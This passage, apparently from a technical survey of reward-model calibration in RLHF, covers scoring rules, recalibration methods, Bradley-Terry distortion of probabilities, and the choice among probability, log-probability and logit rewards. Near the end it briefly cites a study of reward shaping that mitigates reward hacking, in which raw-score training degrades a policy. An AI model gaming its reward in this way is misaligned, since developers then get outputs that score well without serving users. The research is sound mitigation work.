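L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of the expected loss is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest when p equals q, so reporting q is best.

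The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)². Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is proper too.

The absolute error |p − y| is not proper. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless q is one half. If q is 0.6, a forecaster who reports 0.6 has an expected error of 0.48, and one who reports 1 has an expected error of 0.40. A classifier trained to minimise absolute error would learn to report near-certainty even when people are almost evenly divided.

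The formula for the Brier score also shows how to separate calibration from usefulness. Suppose a classifier reports p_k for every comparison in group k, and the label occurs with frequency f_k in that group. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ_k (n_k/n)(p_k − f_k)² + Σ_k (n_k/n) f_k(1 − f_k)

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures refinement, and it is small when the classifier sorts comparisons into groups where nearly everyone makes the same choice. The logarithmic score splits the same way, with the KL divergence between f_k and p_k in the first sum and the entropy of f_k in the second.

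| Reward model | ECE | Miscalibration | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The invented model above | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| The same model, reporting 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The model that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect ECE and the worst Brier score. The invented model is miscalibrated but much more useful. Correcting its probabilities improves its Brier score only slightly, because most of the remaining loss comes from comparisons it can't predict.

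Refinement depends on what the classifier can detect. Suppose pairs of medical answers recommend different doses, and pharmacists agree almost unanimously on which is safe. A classifier with no information about drugs can't tell the doses apart, so it is calibrated if it reports 0.5 for every pair, while one that can identify the safe dose is calibrated if it reports 0.99. The stakes for the patient are the same in both cases. Even calibrated confidence therefore partly measures how easily a particular classifier can tell the labels apart.

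Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric when it comes from real variation in the labels. A confidence of 0.6 can reflect either one. People may split 60 to 40 on each pair, or they may be unanimous on every pair while the classifier identifies their choice only 60% of the time. ECE does not distinguish between these two cases.

### Recalibration

A developer can often correct miscalibration without retraining the classifier. The developer needs comparisons that were not used in training but resemble those the classifier will score later. For each comparison, the developer records the classifier's logit z and the human label y, then fits a function that converts the logits into better-calibrated probabilities.

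Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, so the new confidence is σ(z/T). A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the held-out data, an objective that *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes out for any number of labels. With two labels, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

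Σ_i z_i (σ(z_i/T) − y_i) = 0

which a computer can solve in a fraction of a second. Suppose a reward model gives a score gap of 1 to 100 held-out comparisons and a gap of 3 to another 100. Its confidences are 0.73 and 0.95, but people choose the favoured answer only 62 times in the first group and 82 times in the second. The best temperature is almost exactly 2, which changes the confidences to σ(0.5) = 0.62 and σ(1.5) = 0.82.

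A single temperature worked for both groups because the example's gaps were all too large by the same factor. Temperature scaling can't change the ratio between two gaps, so it has the same effect on the trained policy as adjusting β.

Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number, b, so the new confidence is σ(az + b). The developer fits a and b together by minimising the same loss. The extra term is useful for success classifiers whose training data contained too many successes. In the training data for Han and colleagues' heart classifier, for example, hearts made up 10% of messages, compared with only about 0.1% of real messages. If the researchers enriched the data by sampling at random from hearts and from other messages, they multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of message. Setting a = 1 and b = −ln 111, or about −4.7, would undo this, changing a confidence of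 10% to 0.1% and one of 90% to 7.5%. Temperature scaling couldn't make this correction because it never changes a confidence of 50%.

For pairwise comparisons, swapping the two answers changes z to −z and should change the confidence from p to 1 − p. This happens for every pair only if b = 0, which reduces Platt scaling to temperature scaling with a = 1/T.

Isotonic regression finds the function from scores to probabilities that has the smallest squared error, requiring only that a higher score never receives a lower probability. The function need not be a logistic curve. The standard procedure is called pooling adjacent violators. Suppose five held-out examples, ordered from lowest score to highest, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are out of order, so the procedure replaces both with their average, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

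1. Start by giving each example its own label as its probability: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. Look for a probability that is higher than the next one. The second example has 1 and the third has 0, so they violate the order.
3. Replace both with their average, 0.5, which is the single value with the smallest squared error for the two labels. The sequence is now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
4. Check the neighbours again, because a new average can create a new violation. Here the sequence never falls, so the procedure stops.

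With thousands of examples, this produces a step function that can fit miscalibration of almost any shape, but it overfits when there are only a few. In this example, it assigns a probability of 1 to the two highest scores based on one label each. A probability of 1 has an infinite logit, so a developer would have to limit the logit before using it as a reward.

All three methods adjust the reported probability using only the original score, so they can't separate poems from programs that have the same score. They also don't use any information about how much people care.

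These methods became standard for neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the accurate image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy loss on those images got worse, much as in the experiment by Soudry and colleagues. Some of the 2017 paper's ECE results are below.

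| Network and task | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer network, 100 kinds of image | 16.53% | 1.26% | 4.99% |
| 5-layer network, the same images | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.35% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.65% |
| Topics of Reuters news articles | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.15% |

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling did best on the image tasks and about as well as other methods on text. This suggests that much of the overconfidence came from every logit being exaggerated by the same factor, which would be easy to correct. Temperature scaling did not improve the calibration of the Reuters classifier, which was already well calibrated.

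Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method used a cruder correction. An AI model judged which of two answers better followed a written principle, and researchers used its probabilities as soft labels, meaning training targets between 0 and 1. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6, and found that the trained chatbot behaved better and gave less extreme responses. Clamping needs no held-out human labels, but it removes all distinctions among confident judgments. Every probability above 0.6 becomes 0.6, equivalent to a score gap of 0.41, even if the worse answer in one pair has a spelling mistake and the worse answer in another recommends a lethal dose.

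### What a proper score elicits

Under a proper score, a classifier does best on average by reporting the true probability of the label it is scored on. In the expected losses above, the best report depends only on q, so it is 0.99 for both the medical and the spelling correction. More data, a larger network or better recalibration would only bring the classifier closer to 0.99.

Giving important comparisons more weight in training doesn't solve this. If a developer multiplies the loss on the medical comparison by 500, the expected loss becomes 500 × L(p), which is still lowest at p = q. If the classifier can't predict everything well, the weight will make it more accurate on medical comparisons and less accurate on others, but the target remains 0.99.

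Weighting people's choices changes the classifier's target if the weights depend on which answer each person chose. Suppose 60% of users prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a tactful one, but those who prefer tact care three times as much. If the developer counts each choice of the tactful answer three times, the classifier's best confidence in the blunt answer falls from 0.6 to 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.4), or about 0.33. This is the blunt answer's share of the total strength of preference. But the developer had to know how much each group cared before training, so the classifier only reproduces that information.

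Another option is to change the label by asking people which of two mistakes they would rather have corrected. A calibrated classifier's confidence would still be a frequency, but it would match how often people judge the medical mistake more important to correct.

### A truthful judge and a distorted model

A robotics experiment shows how far the probability of one label can be from the quantity a developer wants. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that predicts what will happen when a robot arm pushes a small cube past an object it should not touch. The model reads a description of the layout and the push, then gives a probability to each of 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching the target or falling off the table. A robot could use these probabilities to decide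 whether a push is safe enough.

The researchers could calculate the true probabilities because they controlled the simulation. For each layout and push, they ran 80 cases covering every combination of four levels of friction, four control delays and five small errors in position. They trained the model on these results until its estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. They then trained it further on comparisons, in which a judge saw one of the cases and truthfully said which of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened.

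The researchers trained on these comparisons in two ways. One treated the model's probabilities as the strengths in a Bradley-Terry model, so that the loss for a winning outcome w and a losing outcome l was

−ln [p(w) / (p(w) + p(l))]

The other used the judge's rule. For each comparison, it added up the model's probabilities for all the outcomes that would have produced the judge's verdict, then took the negative logarithm of the total.

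A simplified case shows why the two methods differ. Suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. When the judge compares "left" with "middle", "left" wins if the cube went left, and "middle" wins if it went right, because "middle" is closer to where the cube ended up. So "middle" beats "left" half the time. Likewise, "middle" beats "right" half the time, and "left" and "right" each beat the other half the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three outcomes have equal strength, which gives "middle" a probability of one third even though it never occurs.

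The second method handles this case correctly. "Left" beats "middle" only when the cube goes left, so a win rate of one half means that the probability of going left is one half. By the same reasoning, the probability of going right is also one half, so the probability of the middle is zero.

In the simplified case, the Bradley-Terry model is perfectly calibrated for the label in its training data. It predicts that each outcome will win half its comparisons, and each one does. But it is a mistake to read its strengths as the probabilities of the outcomes themselves.

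The same thing happened in the full experiment. Before the comparisons, the model assigned 0.8% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in the 80 cases. After Bradley-Terry training with 64 comparisons for each layout and push, it assigned them 39.0% in one run and 43.1% in another. The share was 33.1% with only 16 comparisons, and it did not shrink with 1,024. A calculation made before the experiment showed that the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest at about 37.9%, so collecting more comparisons couldn't have solved the problem. With the same 64 comparisons, the method that used the judge's rule kept the share at 0.5% and 0.6%.

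Some of the misplaced probability went to physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that has dropped below the table but is still on it. When Shi and colleagues removed these outcomes and retrained the models, 27 to 30 points still went to outcomes that never occurred. A finer simulation with 252 cases for each push reduced the total only to 34 to 37 points, so the coarse set of cases was not the main cause.

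The practical harm depended on how the robot used the probabilities. In one trained case, the predicted chance of a hazard was 36.7% when the true chance was 20.0%. With the safety threshold the researchers had chosen before the comparisons, the robot wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. With a success worth 100 points and a hazard worth −300, the average decision was worth 10.3 points after Bradley-Terry training and 13.4 after training with the judge's rule. Resetting the threshold removed this loss, because the model still ranked pushes by risk about as well as before. But resetting it required the true outcomes that the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the researchers set the penalty for a hazard at nine times the reward for a success, the extra caution was an advantage with 64 comparisons.

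This demonstration used one simulated task, one small language model and one kind of judge, and it concerns the probability of an outcome rather than the strength of a preference. In both cases, though, a developer takes a model of who wins a comparison and reads its scores as some other quantity. The second method succeeded because the researchers knew exactly how the outcome determined the judge's verdict. To recover preference strength the same way, a developer would have to know how a utility gap determines a person's choice, and choices alone can't establish that.

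### How well calibrated reward models are

Researchers have begun to measure the calibration of reward models directly. Thies and colleagues tested models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives four answers to each prompt, only one of them correct. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. They sorted these probabilities into ten bins and compared the probabilities in each bin with how often the answers were correct. Their formula divides each answer's reward by the sum of all four rewards. Raw scores from a Bradley-Terry model can be negative, so the formula makes sense for such a model only if "reward" means the exponential of the score.

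Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate. A low ECE does not guarantee accuracy, however, because a model that gives every answer a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero but no ability to pick the best one. The relationship was strongest for the overall leaderboard score, but even there it was imperfect, so accuracy is not a reliable substitute for measuring calibration.

The relationship was strongest in the safety category and in "focus", which tests whether a model can detect answers that miss the question. It was weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers can be more or less safe or relevant, so a model's confidence can follow their quality, while one small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong. This explanation is plausible but untested. The category results compare how models rank on overall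 ECE with how they rank on performance in each category, so they don't show that reward models are worse calibrated on mathematics than on safety.

*RewardUQ* trained reward models in four ways, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and measured their calibration on pairs from the original RewardBench. The ECE was typically below 10%. Smaller models gave many probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they gave more extreme ones. Ordinary reward models are probably less well calibrated, because *RewardUQ* chose training settings that kept ECE below 5% on a separate dataset. The higher ECE on RewardBench also suggests that the models lost some calibration on new data.

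An error of 10 percentage points can still change rewards a lot. A model with a confidence of 0.95 when the frequency is 0.85 gives a score gap of 2.9 when it should be 1.7.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The model calculates the chance that one answer beats another from their two sets of probabilities. For a second version, the developers also used labels of bad, normal or good to train the model to place bad answers between 1 and 3, normal ones between 4 and 6, and good ones between 7 and 9.

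| Model | Accuracy on RewardBench | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Trained on preferences | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Trained on preferences and quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The ECE here measures whether the model's probabilities for bad, normal and good match labels checked by people and GPT-4o, so it can't be compared directly with the figures for pairs. The version trained on quality labels also had an advantage, because it was trained on the same three categories used in the test. That fits the general rule that a classifier learns the probability of the label it is trained on. These labels carry some information about the size of an improvement, since going from bad to good is a larger improvement than going from normal to good. But the final reward averages the ratings, which treats the step from 1 to 3 as equal to the step from 7 to 9, and calibration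 on three categories is no evidence that people value those steps equally.

### Whose choices count

In benchmarks like these, each comparison has one official label. If a reward model is calibrated on them, its choice matches the official label in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8. That doesn't show that people would split 80 to 20 on any of those cases. Testing for such a split requires several people's judgments of the same pair.

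In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) define the target as the share of annotators who prefer one answer to the other. They point out that developers often discard this information by keeping only the majority's choice, even when several people judge a pair. In MultiPref, one of the datasets they studied, the more popular answer received an average of only 63% of the votes.

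A classifier trained on majority labels can be perfectly calibrated and still exaggerate agreement, because it predicts how most of a panel will vote. Suppose each label is the majority choice of five people drawn at random. If 55% of people prefer formal wording, the panel chooses it 59% of the time. If 99% prefer the corrected medical answer, the panel chooses it 99.999% of the time.

| Share of the population | Score gap from individual choices | Majority of five | Score gap from majority choices |
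|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 59.3% | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99.999% | 11.5 |

Both classifiers would pass a calibration test on their own labels. The larger gaps come entirely from the way the developer counted votes.

Keeping the vote shares solves this problem, but a single Bradley-Terry model may not match them all, as in the earlier example of the blunt, tactful and evasive answers. Halpern and colleagues instead train a set of reward models and give each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the models that score one answer above another equals the share of people who prefer that answer. Two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, one for each group of users, would reproduce every vote share in that example.

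A small group of reward models is provably enough for a good approximation of the vote shares, although finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally hard even when the vote shares are known exactly. A practical method trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains the next on the remaining errors, and then readjusts the weights. In tests on four datasets, three labeled by human annotators and one by AI models, groups of two to four reward models generally matched the vote shares better than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority.

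That comparison is less demanding than it may appear, because the single model was counted as predicting 100% for the majority's choice in every pair and so could not express a close vote. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can assign a probability of 60%, and the results don't show how much better the group is than such a model. Calibration is also difficult to measure with few annotators. If a population is evenly divided, a panel of four will be unanimous one time in eight, and even a perfectly calibrated group of models will then seem to be wrong.

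Vote shares also depend on who votes. A classifier calibrated to ordinary raters might give 0.5 for the two answers that recommend different doses, while one calibrated to pharmacists might give 0.99. A calibration test can't determine which group the developer should ask. Pharmacists are the obvious choice for a medical dose, but for the tone of an answer it makes more sense to ask the people who will read it.

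Halpern and colleagues' definition uses only the order in which each reward model ranks the answers. Multiplying all of one model's scores by 100 would not change how well calibrated the group is. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore show what share of users prefer the blunt answer and what share prefer the tactful one, but not how strong those preferences are.

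## Turning a probability into a reward

Even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, the developer has to decide how much reward to give the policy for an output with a confidence of, for example, 0.8. The obvious candidates are the probability p, its logarithm ln p, and the logit ln(p/(1 − p)). *TOPReward* uses a probability, *SERL* uses a logarithm, and the score gaps of a Bradley-Terry reward model are logits. All three increase with p, so they rank outputs in the same order, but they differ greatly in how much more reward the better output gets.

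### Three rewards from one probability

| Change in probability | Gain in p | Gain in ln p | Gain in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

Using the probability p as the reward trains a policy to maximize its expected number of successes. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds ten successes per hundred attempts and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds nine, so the two changes increase the reward by almost the same amount. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one success per hundred, so the reward barely increases.

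When the reward is ln p, a policy gains most by improving outputs that are almost certain to fail. Equal ratios of p give equal differences in ln p, so raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1. When p is close to 1, changes in ln p are about the same size as changes in p.

Using logits as the reward also encourages a policy to push probabilities close to 1. Raising the classifier's probability for an output from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the reward by 2.31, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the reward by 2.20, even though the second change adds 40 successes per hundred. Classifiers are also least reliable when estimating such extreme probabilities.

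### How the policy responds

For a single prompt, the objective with the KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

An appendix by Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derives the best policy in a few lines. Start with the candidate

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

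r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. DPO uses the rearranged formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which is why the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the result the foundation of such methods.

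The formula shows what each function of the probability does to the odds of answer A against answer B.

| Reward | Training multiplies the odds of A against B by |
|---|---|
| p | e^((p_A − p_B)/β) |
| ln p | (p_A / p_B)^(1/β) |
| Logit | (odds of success for A / odds of success for B)^(1/β) |

Suppose the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.999 to A and 0.99 to B. With β = 1, using the logit as the reward multiplies the odds of A over B by about 10, while using p or ln p multiplies them by 1.009. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 11 billion for the logit and 1.09 for p and ln p.

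These differences disappear when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is no penalty. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that every increasing function of the probability then leads to the same best policy, which always gives the top-scoring answer. The choice matters when training has to trade off the reward against the penalty, or one prompt against another.

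### A general objective

A preference classifier gives a probability for a pair of answers, so a developer needs some way to turn pairs into a reward for a single answer. Azar and colleagues do this by comparing each answer from the policy with answers from a fixed comparison policy μ. The objective is

E[Ψ(P(y over y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The reward for an answer y is therefore the average of Ψ(P) over the comparison answers y′.

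If Ψ is the logit and the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y over y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ subtracts the same constant from every answer's score, which doesn't affect the policy. The objective then has the same solution as DPO and standard training on a reward model. So a developer who uses either method has chosen the logit, perhaps without realizing it. Azar and colleagues question that choice because it rewards a small increase in a probability near 1 as strongly as a much larger increase around 0.5.

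Their alternative, IPO, makes Ψ the identity function, so the reward is the average probability of winning against an answer drawn from μ. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, the starting model and μ both give each answer half the time, and everyone prefers the first. The first answer's reward is 0.75, since it wins every comparison with the second answer and half of those with itself. The second answer's reward is 0.25. The trained policy gives the first answer 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 0.1. If Ψ were the logit, the policy would give the first answer 100% of the time for every β, because the difference in reward would be infinite.

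The two functions also give different results for ordinary majorities. In the same two-answer setting, the identity gives a reward gap of 0.49 for a preference that 99% of people share and 0.05 for one that 55% share, a ratio of about 10. Under the logit the ratio is about 23, and neither ratio is based on evidence about how much people care.

Azar and colleagues also tried both methods on an invented problem with four actions. Action 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Action 1 beats action 2 99% of the time but loses to actions 3 and 4 75% of the time. Action 2 beats action 3 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, IPO favoured action 4 and DPO favoured action 1, which the researchers attribute to action 1's 99% win rate against action 2. The average win rates below, which weight all four actions equally, suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

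| Action | Average win probability | Average logit | Average logit if 0.99 were 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −1.15 | −1.73 |
| 3 | 0.44 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

When the lopsided result is 0.99, action 4 has both the highest average logit and the highest average win probability. It also has the highest Borda count, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited, evenly spread comparisons would rank it first. The sample of comparisons or the details of training probably contributed to DPO's choice. The general point still holds, because raising 0.99 to 0.999 would put action 1 ahead on the average logit while barely changing its average win probability.

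### Recalibrating a reward

The choice of function also determines whether recalibration affects the trained policy. If the reward is the logit, temperature scaling with a temperature of T makes the best policy proportional to

π_ref(y) e^((z/T)/β) = π_ref(y) e^(z/(βT))

This is exactly the policy that the original logits would produce with a penalty weight of βT. A temperature of 2 with β = 0.1 has the same effect as no recalibration with β = 0.2. The equivalence fails if the developer adds the logit to another reward, such as a safety score, because T then also changes their relative weight.

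If the reward is p or ln p, recalibration changes the relative strengths. The earlier reward model's score gaps of 1 and 3 were twice as large as they should have been. Suppose each gap is the difference between an answer's score and that of a reference answer, which has a confidence of 0.5 against itself. The table compares how much more reward each answer gets than the reference.

| Reward | Larger gain divided by smaller gain, before | The same ratio after scaling with T = 2 |
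|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ln p | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| p | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Overconfidence had pushed both probabilities towards 1, where p and ln p are nearly flat, and so had understated the better answer's advantage. Changing β could not have corrected this.

Platt scaling also adds a constant b to every logit. The constant has no effect with a logit reward, because it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, but it may change a reward of p a great deal. Correcting the heart classifier for its enriched training data turned a confidence of 90% into 7.5% and one of 10% into 0.1%. The gap between two messages with these confidences shrinks from 0.8 to 0.074 in p, grows from 2.2 to 4.3 in ln p, and stays at 4.4 in the logit.

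Isotonic regression causes different problems because it produces a step function. In the earlier example with five held-out labels, it gave the second and third examples the same probability of 0.5, although the classifier had scored them differently. Two outputs on the same step receive the same reward, so training leaves their relative odds as they were in the starting model. At the edge of a step, a negligible difference in score can produce a large difference in reward. Both problems affect all three functions, since equal probabilities have equal logarithms and equal logits.

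For pairs of answers, isotonic regression can also produce probabilities that no set of scores could reproduce. Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. In the held-out data, people choose the favoured answer 70% of the time when the gap is about 1 and 95% of the time when it is about 2. The recalibrated probabilities are then

P(A over B) = 0.7, P(B over C) = 0.7, P(A over C) = 0.95

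Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% preference means a score gap of 0.847. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time, the gap between A and C is 1.69, which implies that people choose A over C 84.5% of the time. If they actually choose A over C 95% of the time, the gap would have to be 2.94. The recalibrated probabilities for all three pairs may be right, but a developer can't give each answer a single score that reproduces all of them.

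The developer can instead skip the conversion and use each answer's average probability of winning as its reward, as IPO does. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, those averages are 0.72, 0.50 and 0.28. A different mixture would give different averages, so the developer has to choose the comparison answers as well as the function.

### The log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue for the logarithm by first saying what training is for. They assume that each answer is either good or not, and that the trained model should write what the starting model would have written if all its answers were good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer under this ideal policy is proportional to

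π_ref(y) × P(good | y)

The optimal-policy formula with β = 1 gives this if the reward is ln P(good | y). Other values of β raise P(good | y) to the power 1/β, which strengthens the preference for good answers when β < 1 and weakens it when β > 1.

For a success classifier, P(good | y) is just its confidence, so the argument supports paying ln p. A single Bradley-Terry score has no such meaning, so Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. The reward becomes

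ln σ(r(y) − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference answer's score. Below the reference, this rises almost one for one with the score. Above it, the curve flattens. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's answers to the prompt fall below.

They justify the flattening by arguing that a person would see little difference between two answers that beat a good reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. This is reasonable when the reference is good, but the choice of reference effectively sets how good an answer must be before further improvement earns little extra reward. If the reference were dangerously wrong medical advice, nearly everyone would prefer both a barely adequate answer and an excellent one to it, and the log-sigmoid would give the two almost equal rewards.

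They tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. Two separate models judged the results. At every distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, the log-sigmoid produced a higher win rate than the raw score. Comparing policies at equal distances matters because a flatter reward might otherwise win just by acting like a larger β. The policy trained on raw scores also relied more on answering in lists and telling users to consult a professional.

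Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the formula, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made the results worse. This leaves the cut-off fixed at zero, which can be far too low for one prompt and far too high for another.

#### Adding two rewards

The function matters even more when a developer adds up several rewards, because it can then change which answer ranks first. Wang and colleagues compare two answers on two qualities. One answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, while the other beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second.

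| Reward | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Sum of ln p | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The logit sums tie because extreme confidence about one quality makes up for a mediocre result on the other. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum of log probabilities is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good on both counts. This assumes that the two judgments are independent given the prompt and answer.

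In experiments on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the sum of log-sigmoids did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores. It also did better without reinforcement learning, when the system picked the top answer out of as many as 191, so its advantage did not depend on more stable training. But requiring an answer to be good on both qualities is a value judgment that treats failures of helpfulness and safety as equally disqualifying.

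#### Comparing the functions in practice

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend using the probability itself, σ(r(y) − r_ref), as the reward, averaged over several reference answers. They trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on different versions of the same kind of reward and had another model compare its answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and a trained model no better than the starting model would score 50%.

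| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the prompts |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid, averaged over reference answers | 70.8% |
| Raw score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |

The last row shows that the sigmoid's curve is not the main cause of the improvement. Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores so far did nearly as well, even though it is linear and so preserves the relative sizes of all the gaps at any given moment. All these runs used the same small KL weight of 0.005, and shrinking the reward has much the same effect as raising that weight. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues improved the win rate by raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1. They also report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best policy found during training, and mainly kept later ones from deteriorating. With one of the four language models they tried, the raw score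 caused no collapse.

Zhang and Ranganath ran a broader comparison of 72 combinations of function, KL weight, dataset and type of preference classifier. Average win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and none of p, ln p and the logit was consistently best. For example, with a Bradley-Terry reward and β = 0.1, the logit and p both won about 70% of the time on one dataset, but on the other the logit won 67% and p only 54%. How well each run minimised its training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of function did. So the choice of function changes the ideal policy, but current training methods often miss that policy by enough to hide the difference.

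These experiments all measure success by how often one answer beats another. They can't show which function best represents the size of an improvement, because a large win and a small win count the same.

### One goal with a fixed value

There are tasks for which the probability is exactly the right reward. Suppose a robot has to put a plug in its socket, every success is worth V_s and every failure is worth V_f. The expected utility of a state in which the robot succeeds with probability p is

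p V_s + (1 − p) V_f = V_f + p (V_s − V_f)

Expected utility is linear in p. Since V_s and V_f are constant, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the probability of success.

Using the logarithm or the logit of the probability as the reward can lead this robot to choose the wrong plan when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the socket is equally likely to be tight or loose, and the robot has to choose a method before it finds out which.

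| Method | Chance of success, tight or loose | Average p | Average ln p | Average logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 or 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.86 | 0.41 |
| Extreme | 0.99 or 0.05 | 0.52 | −1.50 | 0.83 |

The mixed method puts the most plugs into sockets, but only a reward of p selects it. A reward of ln p selects the steady method because that method avoids very low probabilities. A reward equal to the logit selects the extreme method because near-certain success with one type of socket outweighs near-certain failure with the other.

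This argument relies on calibration more than the others do. If the classifier is calibrated on the policy's own attempts, rewarding each attempt with its predicted probability of success, p, gives the same average reward as giving 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the classifier assigns 0.9 to attempts that succeed half the time, the reward exceeds their expected utility by 0.4.

Using the probability of success as a reward also assumes that success and failure each have a fixed value. A slightly useful chatbot answer and one that prevents a serious mistake may both count as successes, and then the probability of success no longer determines expected utility.

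### Win rate as the aim

A developer can also decide that winning comparisons is the goal. Zhang and Ranganath support this with a theorem about evaluations that use only preference data. For a single prompt and pair of answers, they require the model's score to rise with the probability that people prefer its answer. Across many prompts and answers, they require the evaluation to weight each case by how often it occurs. They prove that the only evaluations meeting both conditions are averages of h(P), where P is the preference probability and h is any increasing function.

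They conclude that everything in preference learning should be understood through win rate. But h can be the identity, the logarithm or the logit, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. The second condition also rules out giving a rare prompt extra weight because it is important. That restriction is fair when a developer has only preference data, but it is also a good reason to collect other kinds of data.

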